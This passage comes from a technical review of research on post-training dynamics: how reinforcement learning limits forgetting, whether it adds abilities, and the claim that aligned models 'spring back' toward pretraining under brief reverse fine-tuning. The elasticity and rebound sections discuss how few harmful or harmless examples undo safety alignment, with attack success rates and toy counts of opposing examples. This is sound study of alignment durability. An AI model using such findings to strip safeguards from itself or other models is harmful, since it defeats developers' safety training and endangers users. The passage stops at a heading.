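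In practice, reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the starting model even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on maths, science questions and the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-weight robot model on picking up a can. They used the same prompts for SFT and for reinforcement learning with no KL penalty, and tried dozens of settings for each. At the same performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their old abilities, while those trained with SFT lost a great deal, especially in maths.

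The KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task predicted forgetting. In a small image experiment it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models it explained 71%. Reinforcement learning was not essential for limiting forgetting. When Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the set of correct labels closest to the original model's predictions and used it for SFT, the network forgot even less than under reinforcement learning.

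They attribute the effect to on-policy training, in which the model learns from responses it has just generated. Reinforcement learning also penalises wrong answers, which could have explained the effect instead. To separate the two, they trained one model only on its own correct responses, with no penalty for wrong ones, and it behaved like full reinforcement learning. A method that penalised wrong answers but used only examples the model hadn't generated behaved like SFT.

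Suppose a model answers a problem wrongly 60% of the time, correctly by method B 30% of the time, and correctly by method C 10% of the time. If we keep only its correct responses, 75% use B and 25% use C. This is the always-correct distribution closest to the original, by Dymetman's result, and it is ln(1/0.4), or 0.9 nats, away. SFT on a textbook that uses only method C would train the model toward a distribution 2.3 nats away. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that on-policy training with a reward of 1 or 0 converges to the closest always-correct model if the set of models the network can represent is convex, meaning that it includes every blend of its members. Real networks don't satisfy the convexity condition.

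The limit of this process is Bayesian conditioning, the starting model given that its answer is correct. A standard equation for trial-and-error learning also gives the intermediate steps. In the replicator equation, which *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) describes as a Bayesian filter, the logarithm of each option's probability grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward. If the rewards are fixed, the odds between responses a and b after time t are

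ln[π(a)/π(b)] = ln[π₀(a)/π₀(b)] + t [r(a) − r(b)]

This is the formula for KL-regularised reinforcement learning with t in place of 1/β, so stopping early has the same effect as a penalty.

Ordinary policy-gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, deviates from this ideal. If each response has its own adjustable score, method B's score initially rises three times as fast as C's because B comes up three times as often. The odds of B over C then grow beyond 3 to 1, where the replicator equation would keep them, and rarer correct methods can disappear.

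Reinforcement learning's advantage over SFT is also less clear in released models. Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting after both, but the finished models they compared differed in data as well as training method. In a more closely matched comparison, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that SFT lowered scores on six general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test their principle on the largest models.

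### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

If post-training only reweights responses that a base model already gives, pretraining limits what post-training can achieve. Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Reinforcement learning improved first attempts in maths, programming and visual reasoning, but the base models overtook the trained ones when both had many attempts. With 128 attempts on one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-weight base model led its trained version by about 9 points. The base models could solve nearly every problem that the trained models could. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, did expand the set of problems a model could solve. Restoring a small KL penalty left first attempts about as good but greatly lowered pass@128, although in theory the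 penalty should preserve variety.

Replies pointed out that a model can solve new problems even as its total falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during training, while the model lost the ability to solve others. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) found that with a standard method, 5.4% of problems were newly solved and 6.3% were lost. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, applying reinforcement learning directly to unfinished base models raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The most favourable result comes from *KARL* (2026), which trained a model for multi-step search tasks. After three rounds, the trained model's best score in two attempts exceeded the original model's best in sixteen.

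However, sixteen failed attempts don't show that a model lacks the solution to a problem. If its chance of success is 1 in 10,000 per attempt, it has only a 2.5% chance of solving the problem even once in 256 attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got wrong before a short training run and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts each.

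Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights with the reasoning models they were trained from. Where the original model often ran out of space before answering, most of the change was in how often the model finished. Otherwise, the trained models were mainly more reliable on problems the original could already solve at least sometimes. Problems the original got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 points on any of four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, 3.5% still counted as new after further sampling or reading. Yang notes that other researchers report larger gains from prolonged training.

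By November 2026, researchers had begun to ask when reinforcement learning produces new abilities, instead of whether it does. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer depends on what the model can do beforehand. If it sometimes produces a full solution, training makes that solution more common. If it has every component skill but rarely combines them, training may teach the combination. In an earlier experiment by Yuan and colleagues, which Qu reviews, a model was taught two functions, f and g, and then learned to compute f(g(x)) through reinforcement learning. In Qu's own tests on three small models, reinforcement learning did not work when a model had mastered every step but never produced a complete solution, because there was nothing to reward. A modest number of worked examples of combining the steps made success possible, and reinforcement learning then improved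 the results substantially.

The claim that post-training only reweights responses the pretrained model could already produce can't be tested unless we specify how many attempts the pretrained model gets. A language model gives almost every response some probability, so without that limit, any new solution can be said to have had a tiny probability before post-training.

### Which predictions survive

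Several predictions of the Bayesian account require training to follow Bayes' rule almost exactly. One is that a larger pretraining corpus must outweigh a fixed amount of alignment data. In the one-weight model, the learning rate determines how much weight earlier data keeps, so the size of the corpus has no effect. Another is that we can add up the log-odds from each training example and calculate how many refusals will outweigh a given prior. Repeated passes, the order of the data and the step size all change that total. Exact updating would also leave the odds between a careful and an obliging assistant unchanged after data that both predict equally well, but fine-tuning on harmless data can change a model's safety considerably.

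Other predictions require only that training be biased towards the starting model, not that the weights encode a posterior or that the developer count tokens. When many behaviours would satisfy the new data, on-policy training tends to find one close to what the model already does. Behaviour that the reward doesn't measure should therefore mostly persist. Training should easily strengthen a tendency that the model already shows occasionally, but without demonstrations it should struggle to produce one that the model almost never shows.

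But the starting point changes at each stage. When a user fine-tunes a released assistant, training starts from the aligned model, and a bias towards that model should protect its alignment. To explain a return towards pretraining, the account also needs the pretraining distribution to leave a lasting trace in the weights, one that still affects how they change in later training even after post-training has changed the model's behaviour.

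## Do aligned models spring back towards pretraining?

Ji and colleagues argue that the pretraining distribution leaves a lasting trace on a model, an effect they call elasticity. They divide it into two parts. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution. Rebound is an aligned model's tendency to return quickly to that distribution under reverse fine-tuning, or training on data that push against its alignment. They support this with a theorem about compression and a series of fine-tuning experiments. The paper won a Best Paper award at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2025.

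Under their formal definition, a model is elastic if some simple procedure, using a dataset much smaller than the alignment dataset, brings it back to within a small distance of the model it was before alignment. A model that merely starts answering dangerous requests again may not meet this definition, because it could differ from the base model in many other ways.

### Training as compression

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. If the model gives the next token a probability of 1/8, a standard method called arithmetic coding can store that token in about three bits, because −log₂(1/8) = 3. The average number of bits per token is the training loss in different units, so lowering the loss on a dataset also shortens its compressed length. Ji and colleagues therefore study a dataset's compression rate, its compressed length divided by its original length, instead of the loss.

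They picture all possible responses as paths through a branching tree. Each path ends in a leaf, and the leaf's weight is the probability of that response. A model of limited size can represent only the top layers of the tree, and they assume that larger models represent more layers. When a model trains on three datasets together, the probability of a leaf is an average weighted by their sizes:

p(leaf) = [ |D₁| p₁(leaf) + |D₂| p₂(leaf) + |D₃| p₃(leaf) ] / ( |D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃| )

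D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data, and D₃ a still smaller set of later fine-tuning data, called the perturbation. The paper works out the compression rates of D₁ and D₂ under this mixture, then subtracts the logarithm of the number of leaves to make the rates of different datasets comparable.

Let k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|, where k is very large and l is small. According to the theorem, as l grows, the rate for the alignment data changes faster than the rate for the pretraining data by a factor of order k. In the main text, the alignment rate rises and the pretraining rate falls, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the model retaining pretraining text at the expense of alignment text. With a thousand times as much pretraining data as alignment data, alignment would deteriorate roughly a thousand times as fast as the pretraining rate changes.

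"Language Models Resist Alignment" compares the pretraining and post-training datasets to two springs joined end to end. When the pair is pulled, each spring stretches in inverse proportion to its stiffness, so the softer one stretches further. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness, and the change in compression rate corresponds to the stretch.

### Where the factor of k comes from

The proof gives each leaf a relative weight x in each dataset, with 1 as the average. In the mixture, the relative weight of a leaf is (k x₁ + x₂ + l x₃)/(k + 1 + l). As l grows, the logarithm of that weight changes at the rate

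x₃ / (k x₁ + x₂ + l x₃) − 1 / (k + 1 + l)

The first term is what the leaf gains from the new data, and the second is what it loses because the new data dilute everything else. We find the effect on a dataset's code length by averaging this expression over the leaves, weighting each leaf by its frequency in that dataset.

Ji and colleagues assume that the weights in different datasets are independent, so a response that is common in pretraining is no more or less likely to be common in the alignment data. For alignment text, the gain averages about (1/k) × (the average of 1/x₁). This exceeds the loss of about 1/k, because the average of 1/x is always above 1 when the weights vary around an average of 1. For pretraining text, we also weight each leaf by x₁, which cancels the x₁ in the denominator. The gain is then about 1/k too, so it nearly cancels the loss and leaves a remainder of order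 1/k², which is where the factor of k comes from.

The factor therefore comes from size-weighted mixing and independent weights. Ji and colleagues also assume that the weights follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few leaves have very large weights, and name this as the main limitation of their theory. But the Pareto assumption only sets the constant in front. If half the leaves instead have a weight of 0.5 and half a weight of 1.5, the average of 1/x is 4/3. With k = 1,000, the average log probability of alignment text then changes by about 0.00033 nats per unit of l and that of pretraining text by about 0.00000033, again a ratio of a thousand.

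The direction of the change is a more serious problem. In this calculation, the perturbation makes alignment text slightly easier to compress and pretraining text slightly harder. The log probability of alignment text rises because the mixture is almost entirely pretraining data, which give some alignment responses very low probabilities, and independent new data raise those low probabilities on average.

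The published proof obscures this. Its first line puts a minus sign in front of the code length, so a rising rate there means better compression, whereas in the main text a lower rate is better. Both rates also rise in the appendix, while in the main text one rises and the other falls. This second discrepancy arises because the appendix replaces k x₁ + x₂ with k x₁ in the calculation for pretraining text, even though x₂ is as large as the remainder being calculated. If we keep x₂, the signs match those in the main text, but under the appendix's convention they mean that compression improves for alignment text and worsens for pretraining text. The assumptions therefore support the size of the ratio but not the conclusion that alignment suffers.

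If the datasets have no responses in common, a simpler calculation gives no factor of k. The probability of a text is then its probability within its own dataset multiplied by that dataset's share of the mixture. If we add 100 perturbation documents to a million pretraining documents and a thousand alignment documents, the pretraining and alignment shares both fall by 0.01% of their previous values. Both code lengths therefore grow by 0.0001 nats per document, and the larger dataset has no relative advantage. Whether dataset size protects pretraining text thus depends on how the datasets overlap, which the theorem assumes rather than derives.

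### All at once or one after another?

Even with the right signs, the theorem would describe a different procedure from the one developers use. It describes how the best fit changes as D₃ grows, for a model fitted to the union of the three datasets. A project page from Peking University states the theorem differently, with a pretraining corpus that already contains some text resembling the alignment data and some resembling the perturbation, but the model still trains on the union.

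Suppose the alignment data contain a thousand refusals of certain requests, the perturbation contains a hundred compliant answers to the same requests, and pretraining text doesn't cover them. A model fitted to all of this data at once would refuse 91% of the time (1,000 out of 1,100). In practice, the model is trained on the compliant answers last, so the learning rate and the number of steps determine how much the earlier refusals still affect it, as in the one-weight model of the previous section. The fragility that Ji and colleagues want to explain comes from training in sequence, so the case for elasticity rests on their experiments.

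### Is going back easier than going forward?

To test whether models resist alignment, Ji and colleagues put a pretrained model through one pass of SFT and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They had each checkpoint answer a set of held-out prompts. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones (forward alignment) and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones (inverse alignment). If models resist alignment, the training loss should be lower for inverse alignment.

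It was lower in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights, three datasets and three pairs of checkpoints. The size of the difference varied widely:

| Dataset | Closest comparison (backward, forward) | Widest comparison (backward, forward) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.2540, 0.2573 | 0.2268, 0.3229 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.1719, 0.1721 | 0.1825, 0.2429 |
| BeaverTails (safety) | 0.2320, 0.2327 | 0.2277, 0.2709 |

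The median gap is 0.016. Ten of the 27 gaps are below 0.01, and seven of the nine gaps in the Llama 2 and Llama 3 runs on safety data are below 0.02. The agreement across all 27 comparisons is still unlikely to be due to chance, although comparisons that share checkpoints aren't independent.

The meaning of the gaps is less clear. The two directions use different target texts, and the lowest loss a model can reach depends on how predictable the text is. If early checkpoints write more predictable answers, the backward loss will be lower even for a model with no tendency to revert. Training both checkpoints on both sets of answers would separate these explanations. The later checkpoint has also passed through the earlier one's state, so it may retain some of what it learned there. And because the earliest checkpoint has had a third of the SFT data, every comparison measures how easily a model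 returns to an earlier point in SFT, not to the base model.

### More alignment data, faster reversal

The rebound experiments test the question more directly. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 "positive" examples, then on 100, 200, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 "negative" ones. In one task, the models continued IMDb film reviews from their first two to eight tokens, and a classifier counted how many continuations were favourable. In the other, the models answered questions from BeaverTails, a collection of safe and unsafe responses, and a second model scored each answer's safety.

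Models with more positive training started with better scores than models with less, but their scores declined faster and ended up worse. The decline was steep over the first few hundred negative examples and then levelled off. Ji and colleagues attribute the steep decline to rebound, because the model is still far from its pretraining distribution, and the levelling off to resistance, because the model is by then close to that distribution.

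This result is hard to explain as Bayesian updating. Suppose each positive example adds 0.01 to the log-odds of a favourable review and each negative one subtracts 0.01. After 2,000 negative examples, a model that began with 1,000 positive ones has log-odds of −10 plus its prior, and a model that began with 10,000 has +80 plus the same prior. Under Bayesian updating, more positive evidence should always leave the model more positive. The result is also hard to explain with the theorem. A larger alignment dataset makes k smaller, so alignment should become less fragile, but in the experiment the models with the most alignment data fell furthest.

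A simple pull towards pretraining doesn't fully explain it either. If two models are moving towards the same point, the one that starts further away can move faster, but the pull alone wouldn't make it overtake the other. The models must also differ in some other way. For instance, a model trained on 10,000 favourable reviews also learns a lot about how film reviews are written, so when it is then trained on unfavourable ones, it has little left to change except the sentiment.

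The levelling off is also ambiguous, because a score has to level off as it nears its minimum, and any training run levels off once the model predicts its new data well. Ji and colleagues inferred from the scores that the models had approached their pretraining distribution. Comparing the models' probabilities with those of the base model would have been more direct.

Two further experiments on film reviews showed the same pattern. One used DPO for the reversal, with the unfavourable review as the preferred response. The other swapped the order, fine-tuning on unfavourable reviews first and favourable ones second. The effect therefore doesn't depend on SFT or on which sentiment comes first.

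### Larger models and longer pretraining

Ji and colleagues repeated the rebound experiments on different base models. They compared Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, and found that the larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. To test the effect of the amount of pretraining data, they used TinyLlama, a small model whose developers released checkpoints from a single long training run. The checkpoints at 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens showed the same pattern, with the sharpest initial fall at 3.0 trillion. Earlier checkpoints at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 trillion tokens showed the same trend on film reviews. The DPO runs also showed it, for both model size and pretraining data. A Qwen model with 72 billion weights rebounded too, but a single model of that size can't show a trend.

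The TinyLlama comparison is more relevant to the thesis because it varies the amount of pretraining while keeping the model's size and general design fixed. That amount enters the theorem through k, but going from 2.0 to 3.0 trillion tokens raises k by only 50%. The theorem doesn't explain the effect of model size, because size enters only through the depth of the tree, and the ratio of the two rates doesn't depend on depth.

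A faster fall can also have causes unrelated to elasticity. A more capable model generally learns any new task from fewer examples, including writing hostile reviews. We could attribute the faster fall to a stronger pull from pretraining only if we knew that the larger model learned the negative examples faster than it would have learned equally difficult examples leading away from its pretraining distribution. The reversed runs partly provide this control, but their second stage also undid a recent change. Ji and colleagues leave to future work a quantitative test of whether elasticity grows with model size.

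### Rebound without a pull from pretraining

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an explanation of the rebound that doesn't mention the size of the pretraining data. They define the alignment score S as the probability that the model gives an aligned answer, and work out how one small step of SFT changes it. In the simplest case, where an answer is a single token and learning one token doesn't affect the others, the change is proportional to

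S(1 − S) × (driving force + rebound force)

The driving force depends on the training data. It is positive if those data resemble the model's aligned answers more than its other answers, and negative in the opposite case. The rebound force depends only on the model's present answers:

rebound force = −S × N₊ + (1 − S) × N₋

N₊ measures how narrow the model's aligned answers are. We scale the probabilities of these answers to add up to 1, then sum their squares. N₊ equals 1 if the model always refuses in the same words and 0.1 if it chooses equally among ten refusals. N₋ is the same measure for the other answers.

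Both forces come from the ordinary SFT gradient. The driving force raises the probability of the answers in the training data, and the rebound force lowers the probability of the model's current answers. If the training data match the model's current answers exactly, the two forces cancel and the model doesn't change. Because the rebound force is part of the gradient, it acts only during training.

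Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time, always with the same sentence, and otherwise chooses equally among ten compliant answers. The rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If a second model refused just as often but chose equally among ten refusals, the force would be only −0.08. Training both models on the ten compliant answers adds a driving force of −0.1, bringing the totals to −0.99 and −0.18. The model with one standard refusal therefore loses its alignment five and a half times as fast at the start.

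The formula also doesn't use the base model's behavior as a reference point. If aligned and other answers are equally narrow, the rebound force vanishes at S = 50%, whatever the base model did. Pretraining can still matter indirectly, because it shapes the model's current answers and determines how learning one answer affects another. For real models, a matrix called the neural tangent kernel describes those effects, and Huang and colleagues assume that its relative structure stays roughly constant during fine-tuning. Earlier work supports this assumption for short runs of full fine-tuning on base models, but they don't know whether it holds at industrial scale. Their formula for the two forces covers only SFT, and they can't measure the forces in a real network, so their experiments check only whether models behave in ways consistent with the formula.

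### Misaligned models return too

Huang and colleagues first fine-tuned base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B briefly on Alpaca so that they could follow instructions. They trained each model in one direction and then in the opposite direction, with 8,192 examples for each stage and three repetitions with different random seeds. They left Qwen out of the safety tests because even its base version had already had some safety training.

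After the models were trained on safe answers, a few steps of training on unsafe ones returned them to their starting level of safety. This happened regardless of how long the first stage lasted, whereas Ji and colleagues had found that safety fell faster and further after longer alignment training. When the models were first trained on harmful advice and became broadly misaligned, a few steps of training on good advice removed most of the misalignment. Training on film reviews gave the same result in both directions.

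The misaligned models didn't stay misaligned, so the instability isn't specific to alignment. They should have stayed misaligned if the harmful behaviour common in web text were what pulled models away from alignment. This doesn't yet rule out elasticity, because the starting models were mostly harmless on these prompts. Both the aligned and the misaligned models were therefore returning to where they had begun, as an elastic model would. In every case, the second stage also trained the model directly on the behaviour that came back.

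### Narrow training comes undone faster

In the more informative experiment, Huang and colleagues varied the alignment data, using four sets of safe answers to the same dangerous requests. In the narrowest set, every answer was "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." In the second, each answer was drawn at random from ten similar refusals. The third contained ordinary safe answers from a Qwen model, and the fourth had the same answers rewritten in ten styles, such as witty, poetic and technical.

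Models trained on the more varied sets became safer in the first stage. In the second, the models trained on narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when Huang and colleagues compared them at points where they were equally safe. The amount of pretraining was the same for all four sets, so it can't explain the differences. How durable alignment is therefore depends partly on the alignment data, which an explanation based on the ratio of dataset sizes leaves out.

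The order of the four sets was the same when the second stage used Alpaca instead of unsafe answers. Huang and colleagues chose Alpaca because it has little to do with safety, which should make the driving force small and leave mainly the rebound. But the models had already trained on Alpaca before their safety training, so some of the safety they lost in the second stage may reflect a return to that earlier state. A dataset the models had never seen would have avoided this problem.

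### Earlier training leaves a trace

That concern follows from another of their findings. Huang and colleagues added a third stage that repeated the first stage's data. To make the comparison fair, they started it once the second stage had returned the model to within half a percentage point of its original score for safety and sentiment, and within three points for misalignment. The longer the models had trained on a behaviour in the first stage, the faster they relearned it. This held for safe answers, harmful advice, and both kinds of film review.

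Two models can behave equally well on a test and still differ in how easily further training changes them. A developer may repair a misaligned model so that it behaves normally, yet a few more steps of harmful training would make it misaligned again.

Huang and colleagues looked for the trace directly by measuring the probability Gemma-2-2B assigned to the first-stage data after the model's score had returned to the baseline. The table gives the average log probability per token, in nats, over the three repetitions. Values closer to zero mean the model predicts the text better.

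| First-stage data | Starting model | 128 steps, then reversal | 1,024 steps, then reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable reviews | −2.99 | −2.88 | −2.86 |
| Unfavourable reviews | −3.04 | −2.92 | −2.90 |
| Safe answers | −1.38 | −1.15 | −1.04 |
| Harmful advice | −2.33 | −2.16 | −2.14 |

None of the values returned to that of the starting model. After the longest safety training and its reversal, the model was no safer than at the start, but each token of the safe answers was still about 1.4 times as probable. Ji and colleagues use a similar measure, compression, which improves as log probability rises. By that measure, the models had not returned to their original distribution, even though they behaved as they had before.

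Some of the difference may come from the reversal rather than the first stage, because the reversal also used film reviews or answers to the same kinds of question, and training on any such text makes similar text more probable. This explanation best fits the jump between the starting model and the shortest training, which is the largest in most rows. The further rise between 128 and 1,024 steps is better evidence that the first stage leaves a lasting trace, though models with longer first stages may also have needed longer reversals. Huang and colleagues consider their results compatible with elasticity, but point out that a pull towards pretraining can't by itself explain why traces of the models' training history remain.

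### What is the model returning to?

The most direct evidence that aligned models return towards pretraining comes from measuring the distance between models. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 harmless examples from Dolly, a set of 15,000 instructions and answers. They chose the examples by the size of the gradient, which shows how strongly each one would change the model, then measured the KL divergence between each fine-tuned model and its pretrained and aligned versions.

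| Model | Examples chosen | Divergence from pretrained | Divergence from aligned | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Large gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Medium gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Large gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Medium gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

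Before this fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time against Qwen and 3.2% against Llama. The examples that damaged safety most also left the models closest to their pretrained versions. The training data were harmless and contained no unsafe behaviour for the models to learn, and this is the pattern elasticity would produce.

A change of style is a more ordinary explanation, however. The examples with large gradients were mostly classification and short factual questions, where the correct answer is brief but an aligned model would write a paragraph. Training on them makes the model terse. If the pretrained version is also less wordy than the aligned one, this alone would bring the newly trained model closer to the pretrained version. Even after training on the most damaging examples, the Llama model was much closer to its aligned version than to its pretrained one.

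Bach and colleagues also checked whether the damaging examples push the weights back towards their pretrained values, looking only at the thousand weights that alignment had changed most in each part of the network. In the final layer, the gradients pointed slightly more towards the pretrained weights for damaging examples than for others. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, damaging examples scored 0.119 and others 0.104 in one part of the Qwen model, and 0.104 and 0.102 in one part of the Llama model. There was no difference in the middle layers. They call these results preliminary support. Behaviour can also return when the weights hardly do. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), fine-tuning cancelled less than 1% of an earlier edit to a model's weights in each of 20 runs.

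In nearly all these experiments, the model just before the latest change was identical or almost identical to the pretrained model, so a return to one looks like a return to the other. To tell them apart, researchers could train a base model thoroughly towards one behaviour with varied data, then briefly towards another with narrow data, and finally on unrelated text it had never seen. If there is a pull towards pretraining, the base model's behaviour should return. If recent, narrow changes are just the easiest to undo, the model should return to the first behaviour it was trained towards.

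Guo and colleagues came close to this when they repaired damaged assistants with ten safety examples. The repair moved the models away from pretraining and back towards their previous post-training. Because the examples explicitly taught refusal, the experiment doesn't show which way the models would have moved if trained on unrelated text. But it shows that a model can return quickly to a state that pretraining didn't produce. This is easier to explain by a trace of earlier safety training than by the amount of pretraining data.

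## Does the account predict that alignment gets easier to undo as pretraining grows?

Ji and colleagues attribute alignment's fragility to the pretraining data being much larger than the alignment data, so they expect more pretraining to make alignment more fragile. Their compression theorem doesn't establish this, but the Bayesian account might still imply it. Three simple models can show whether it does: counting examples, weighing two hypotheses, and reversing a reward. The calculations below are original, not published results, and apply textbook formulas to invented numbers.

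### What "easier" means

Suppose a developer aligns a model with m examples, and undoing that alignment takes r opposing examples. The simplest measure of how easy the alignment is to undo is r. The ratio r/m compares r with the amount of data used to align the model. Ji and colleagues use this ratio to define inverse alignment, which must take far less data than the alignment did. In their rebound experiments, they instead measure how quickly scores fall, which is closer to a third measure, the share of the gain from alignment that a fixed number of opposing examples removes.

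These measures can conflict. If post-training grows tenfold and r only doubles, alignment has become harder to undo by the count but easier by the ratio. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) makes a similar distinction about the effort of aligning a model in the first place, which he or she writes as aN^α, where N is a measure of capability such as the number of weights. If the alignment budget grows in proportion to N, an α between 0 and 1 means the effort rises but takes up a shrinking share of the budget.

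The result also depends on what we count as undoing alignment. We could require that the model return to its behaviour before post-training, or only that it fall below a fixed standard, such as refusing half of all dangerous requests.

### Counting examples

Suppose the unknown is a single number, the share of answers that are aligned, and that pretraining is worth N observations, of which a share p₀ were aligned. In the beta-binomial model, the usual Bayesian treatment of a proportion, new examples simply add to the old counts. After m aligned and r opposing examples, the expected aligned share is

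(N p₀ + m) / (N + m + r)

Setting this equal to p₀ gives the number of opposing examples that would return the model to its starting point:

r = m (1 − p₀) / p₀

N has cancelled out. The table shows the results for p₀ = 20% and m = 1,000.

| N | Aligned share after post-training | Opposing examples to return to 20% | Opposing examples to reach 25% | Share of gain lost after 500 opposing examples |
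|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 4,000 | 2,800 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 20.1% | 4,000 | already below | 12.5% |

More pretraining (a larger N) makes the model harder to align, but it doesn't reduce the number of opposing examples needed to undo the alignment completely. The same 500 opposing examples also remove a smaller share of the gain from alignment, because a larger N makes the model harder to change in either direction. Alignment looks easier to undo only when measured against the fixed 25% standard, and only because the model with more pretraining started barely above it.

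A developer who noticed the weak result would probably add more post-training. Reaching an aligned share of 90% takes 7N aligned examples, and bringing the share back down to 50% then takes 6.4N opposing ones. Both numbers grow in proportion to N, so undoing the alignment takes more opposing examples as N grows, but their ratio to the aligned examples stays the same.

The formula also poses a problem for elasticity, because the number of opposing examples is less than a tenth of m only if p₀ is above 91%. A small dataset can therefore fully reverse the effect of a large one only if the base model was already almost entirely aligned. The exception is the trivial case where N is so large that post-training hardly changed the model, so there is almost nothing to reverse.

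N is the prior's effective sample size, not the number of pretraining tokens. *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (Evans, Guttman and Li, 2017) shows how to convert a person's beliefs about proportions into counts. Someone who is 99% sure that a proportion lies between 25% and 75%, and thinks 50% most likely, has a prior worth about 24 observations. In another example, the person is equally sure about four proportions, each within a range of 10 percentage points, and the prior is worth about 2,560 observations. These counts depend on how precise the person's beliefs are, not on how much the person has read.

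Counting also gives an example the same weight no matter when it appears in training, which is doubtful for real models. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) concludes from earlier safety research that the stage of training at which data appear affects how durably they shape the model.

### Weighing two hypotheses

Now suppose the model is weighing an aligned character against a misaligned one. Pretraining leaves the log-odds of the aligned character at L₀. Each aligned example adds w, and each opposing example subtracts w. After m aligned examples, the number of opposing examples that restores even odds is

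r = m + L₀/w

With 100 aligned examples worth 0.1 each, post-training always adds 10 to the log-odds:

| Log-odds after pretraining | After post-training | Opposing examples to even odds | Opposing examples to full return | Gain in probability lost after 20 opposing examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | +8 | 80 | 100 | 0.2% |
| −5 | +5 | 50 | 100 | 4% |
| −8 | +2 | 20 | 100 | 43% |
| −11 | −1 | already below | 100 | 82% |

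This calculation can support the scaling claim. If more pretraining moves the starting log-odds from −5 to −8 and post-training stays the same, it takes 20 opposing examples instead of 50 to bring the odds of a safe answer down to even. The gain in probability also disappears much faster, but on the log-odds scale 20 opposing examples remove a fifth of the gain in every row. A researcher could therefore find a strong effect of scale by reporting only the percentage of safe answers, but no effect by reporting log-odds.

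But the model with less margin would also look worse before anyone tried to undo its alignment. The misaligned character has a probability of 0.7% at +5 and 12% at +2. If another equal increase in pretraining moved the starting point to −11, the same post-training would leave the misaligned character more likely than the aligned one. So as pretraining grew, alignment would first become easier to undo, and then post-training would stop working. Ordinary safety tests should reveal the decline.

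Developers can prevent this by training each model to the same standard. If they always stop at +5, it takes 50 opposing examples to restore even odds, whatever the starting point. A model that starts at −5 needs 100 aligned examples to reach +5, and one that starts at −8 needs 130, so the ratio of opposing to aligned examples, r/m, falls from 0.50 to 0.38. By that measure alignment has become easier to undo, although an attacker would need just as much data as before.

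The argument so far assumes that pretraining supplies evidence against the aligned character. If it supplies evidence in favour, the odds of the aligned character start higher, and more pretraining makes alignment harder to undo. Tice and colleagues found that after the same post-training, a model with extra pretraining text about well-behaved AI gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for an ordinary model. The log-odds of an aligned answer were therefore +2.3 and +0.7. If each opposing example subtracted 0.1, it would take 23 examples to bring the first model to even odds and 7 to bring the second. However, extra text about misbehaving AI also left a model less misaligned than the ordinary one after post-training, which an account with two fixed hypotheses can't explain.

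The effect of each example may also depend on how many came before it. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* models the log-odds of a persona as b + γn^(1−α), where n is the number of examples in the prompt, b is the starting log-odds, and γ and α are fitted constants. If α is above zero, each further example adds less than the one before. For Llama-3.1-8B, the points at which the formula predicted the persona would become more likely than not correlated at 0.97 with the observed points.

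That result concerns prompts, and fine-tuning may not follow the same curve. If it did, diminishing returns would make a thin margin easier to undo. With evidence growing as the square root of the number of examples, 100 aligned examples would again add 10. If opposing examples were counted separately, starting from zero, 25 of them would return a model that began at −5 to even odds, and 4 would do so for one that began at −8.

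A larger network could make alignment easier to undo even without more pretraining data. Arora and colleagues found that SFT shifts the prior more slowly in larger networks. Suppose each example shifts the log-odds by 0.06 in a larger network instead of 0.1. The same 100 aligned examples then move the model from −5 to only +1, and 17 opposing examples restore even odds, even though each of these also has less effect. Returning all the way to −5 still takes 100.

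### Reversing a reward

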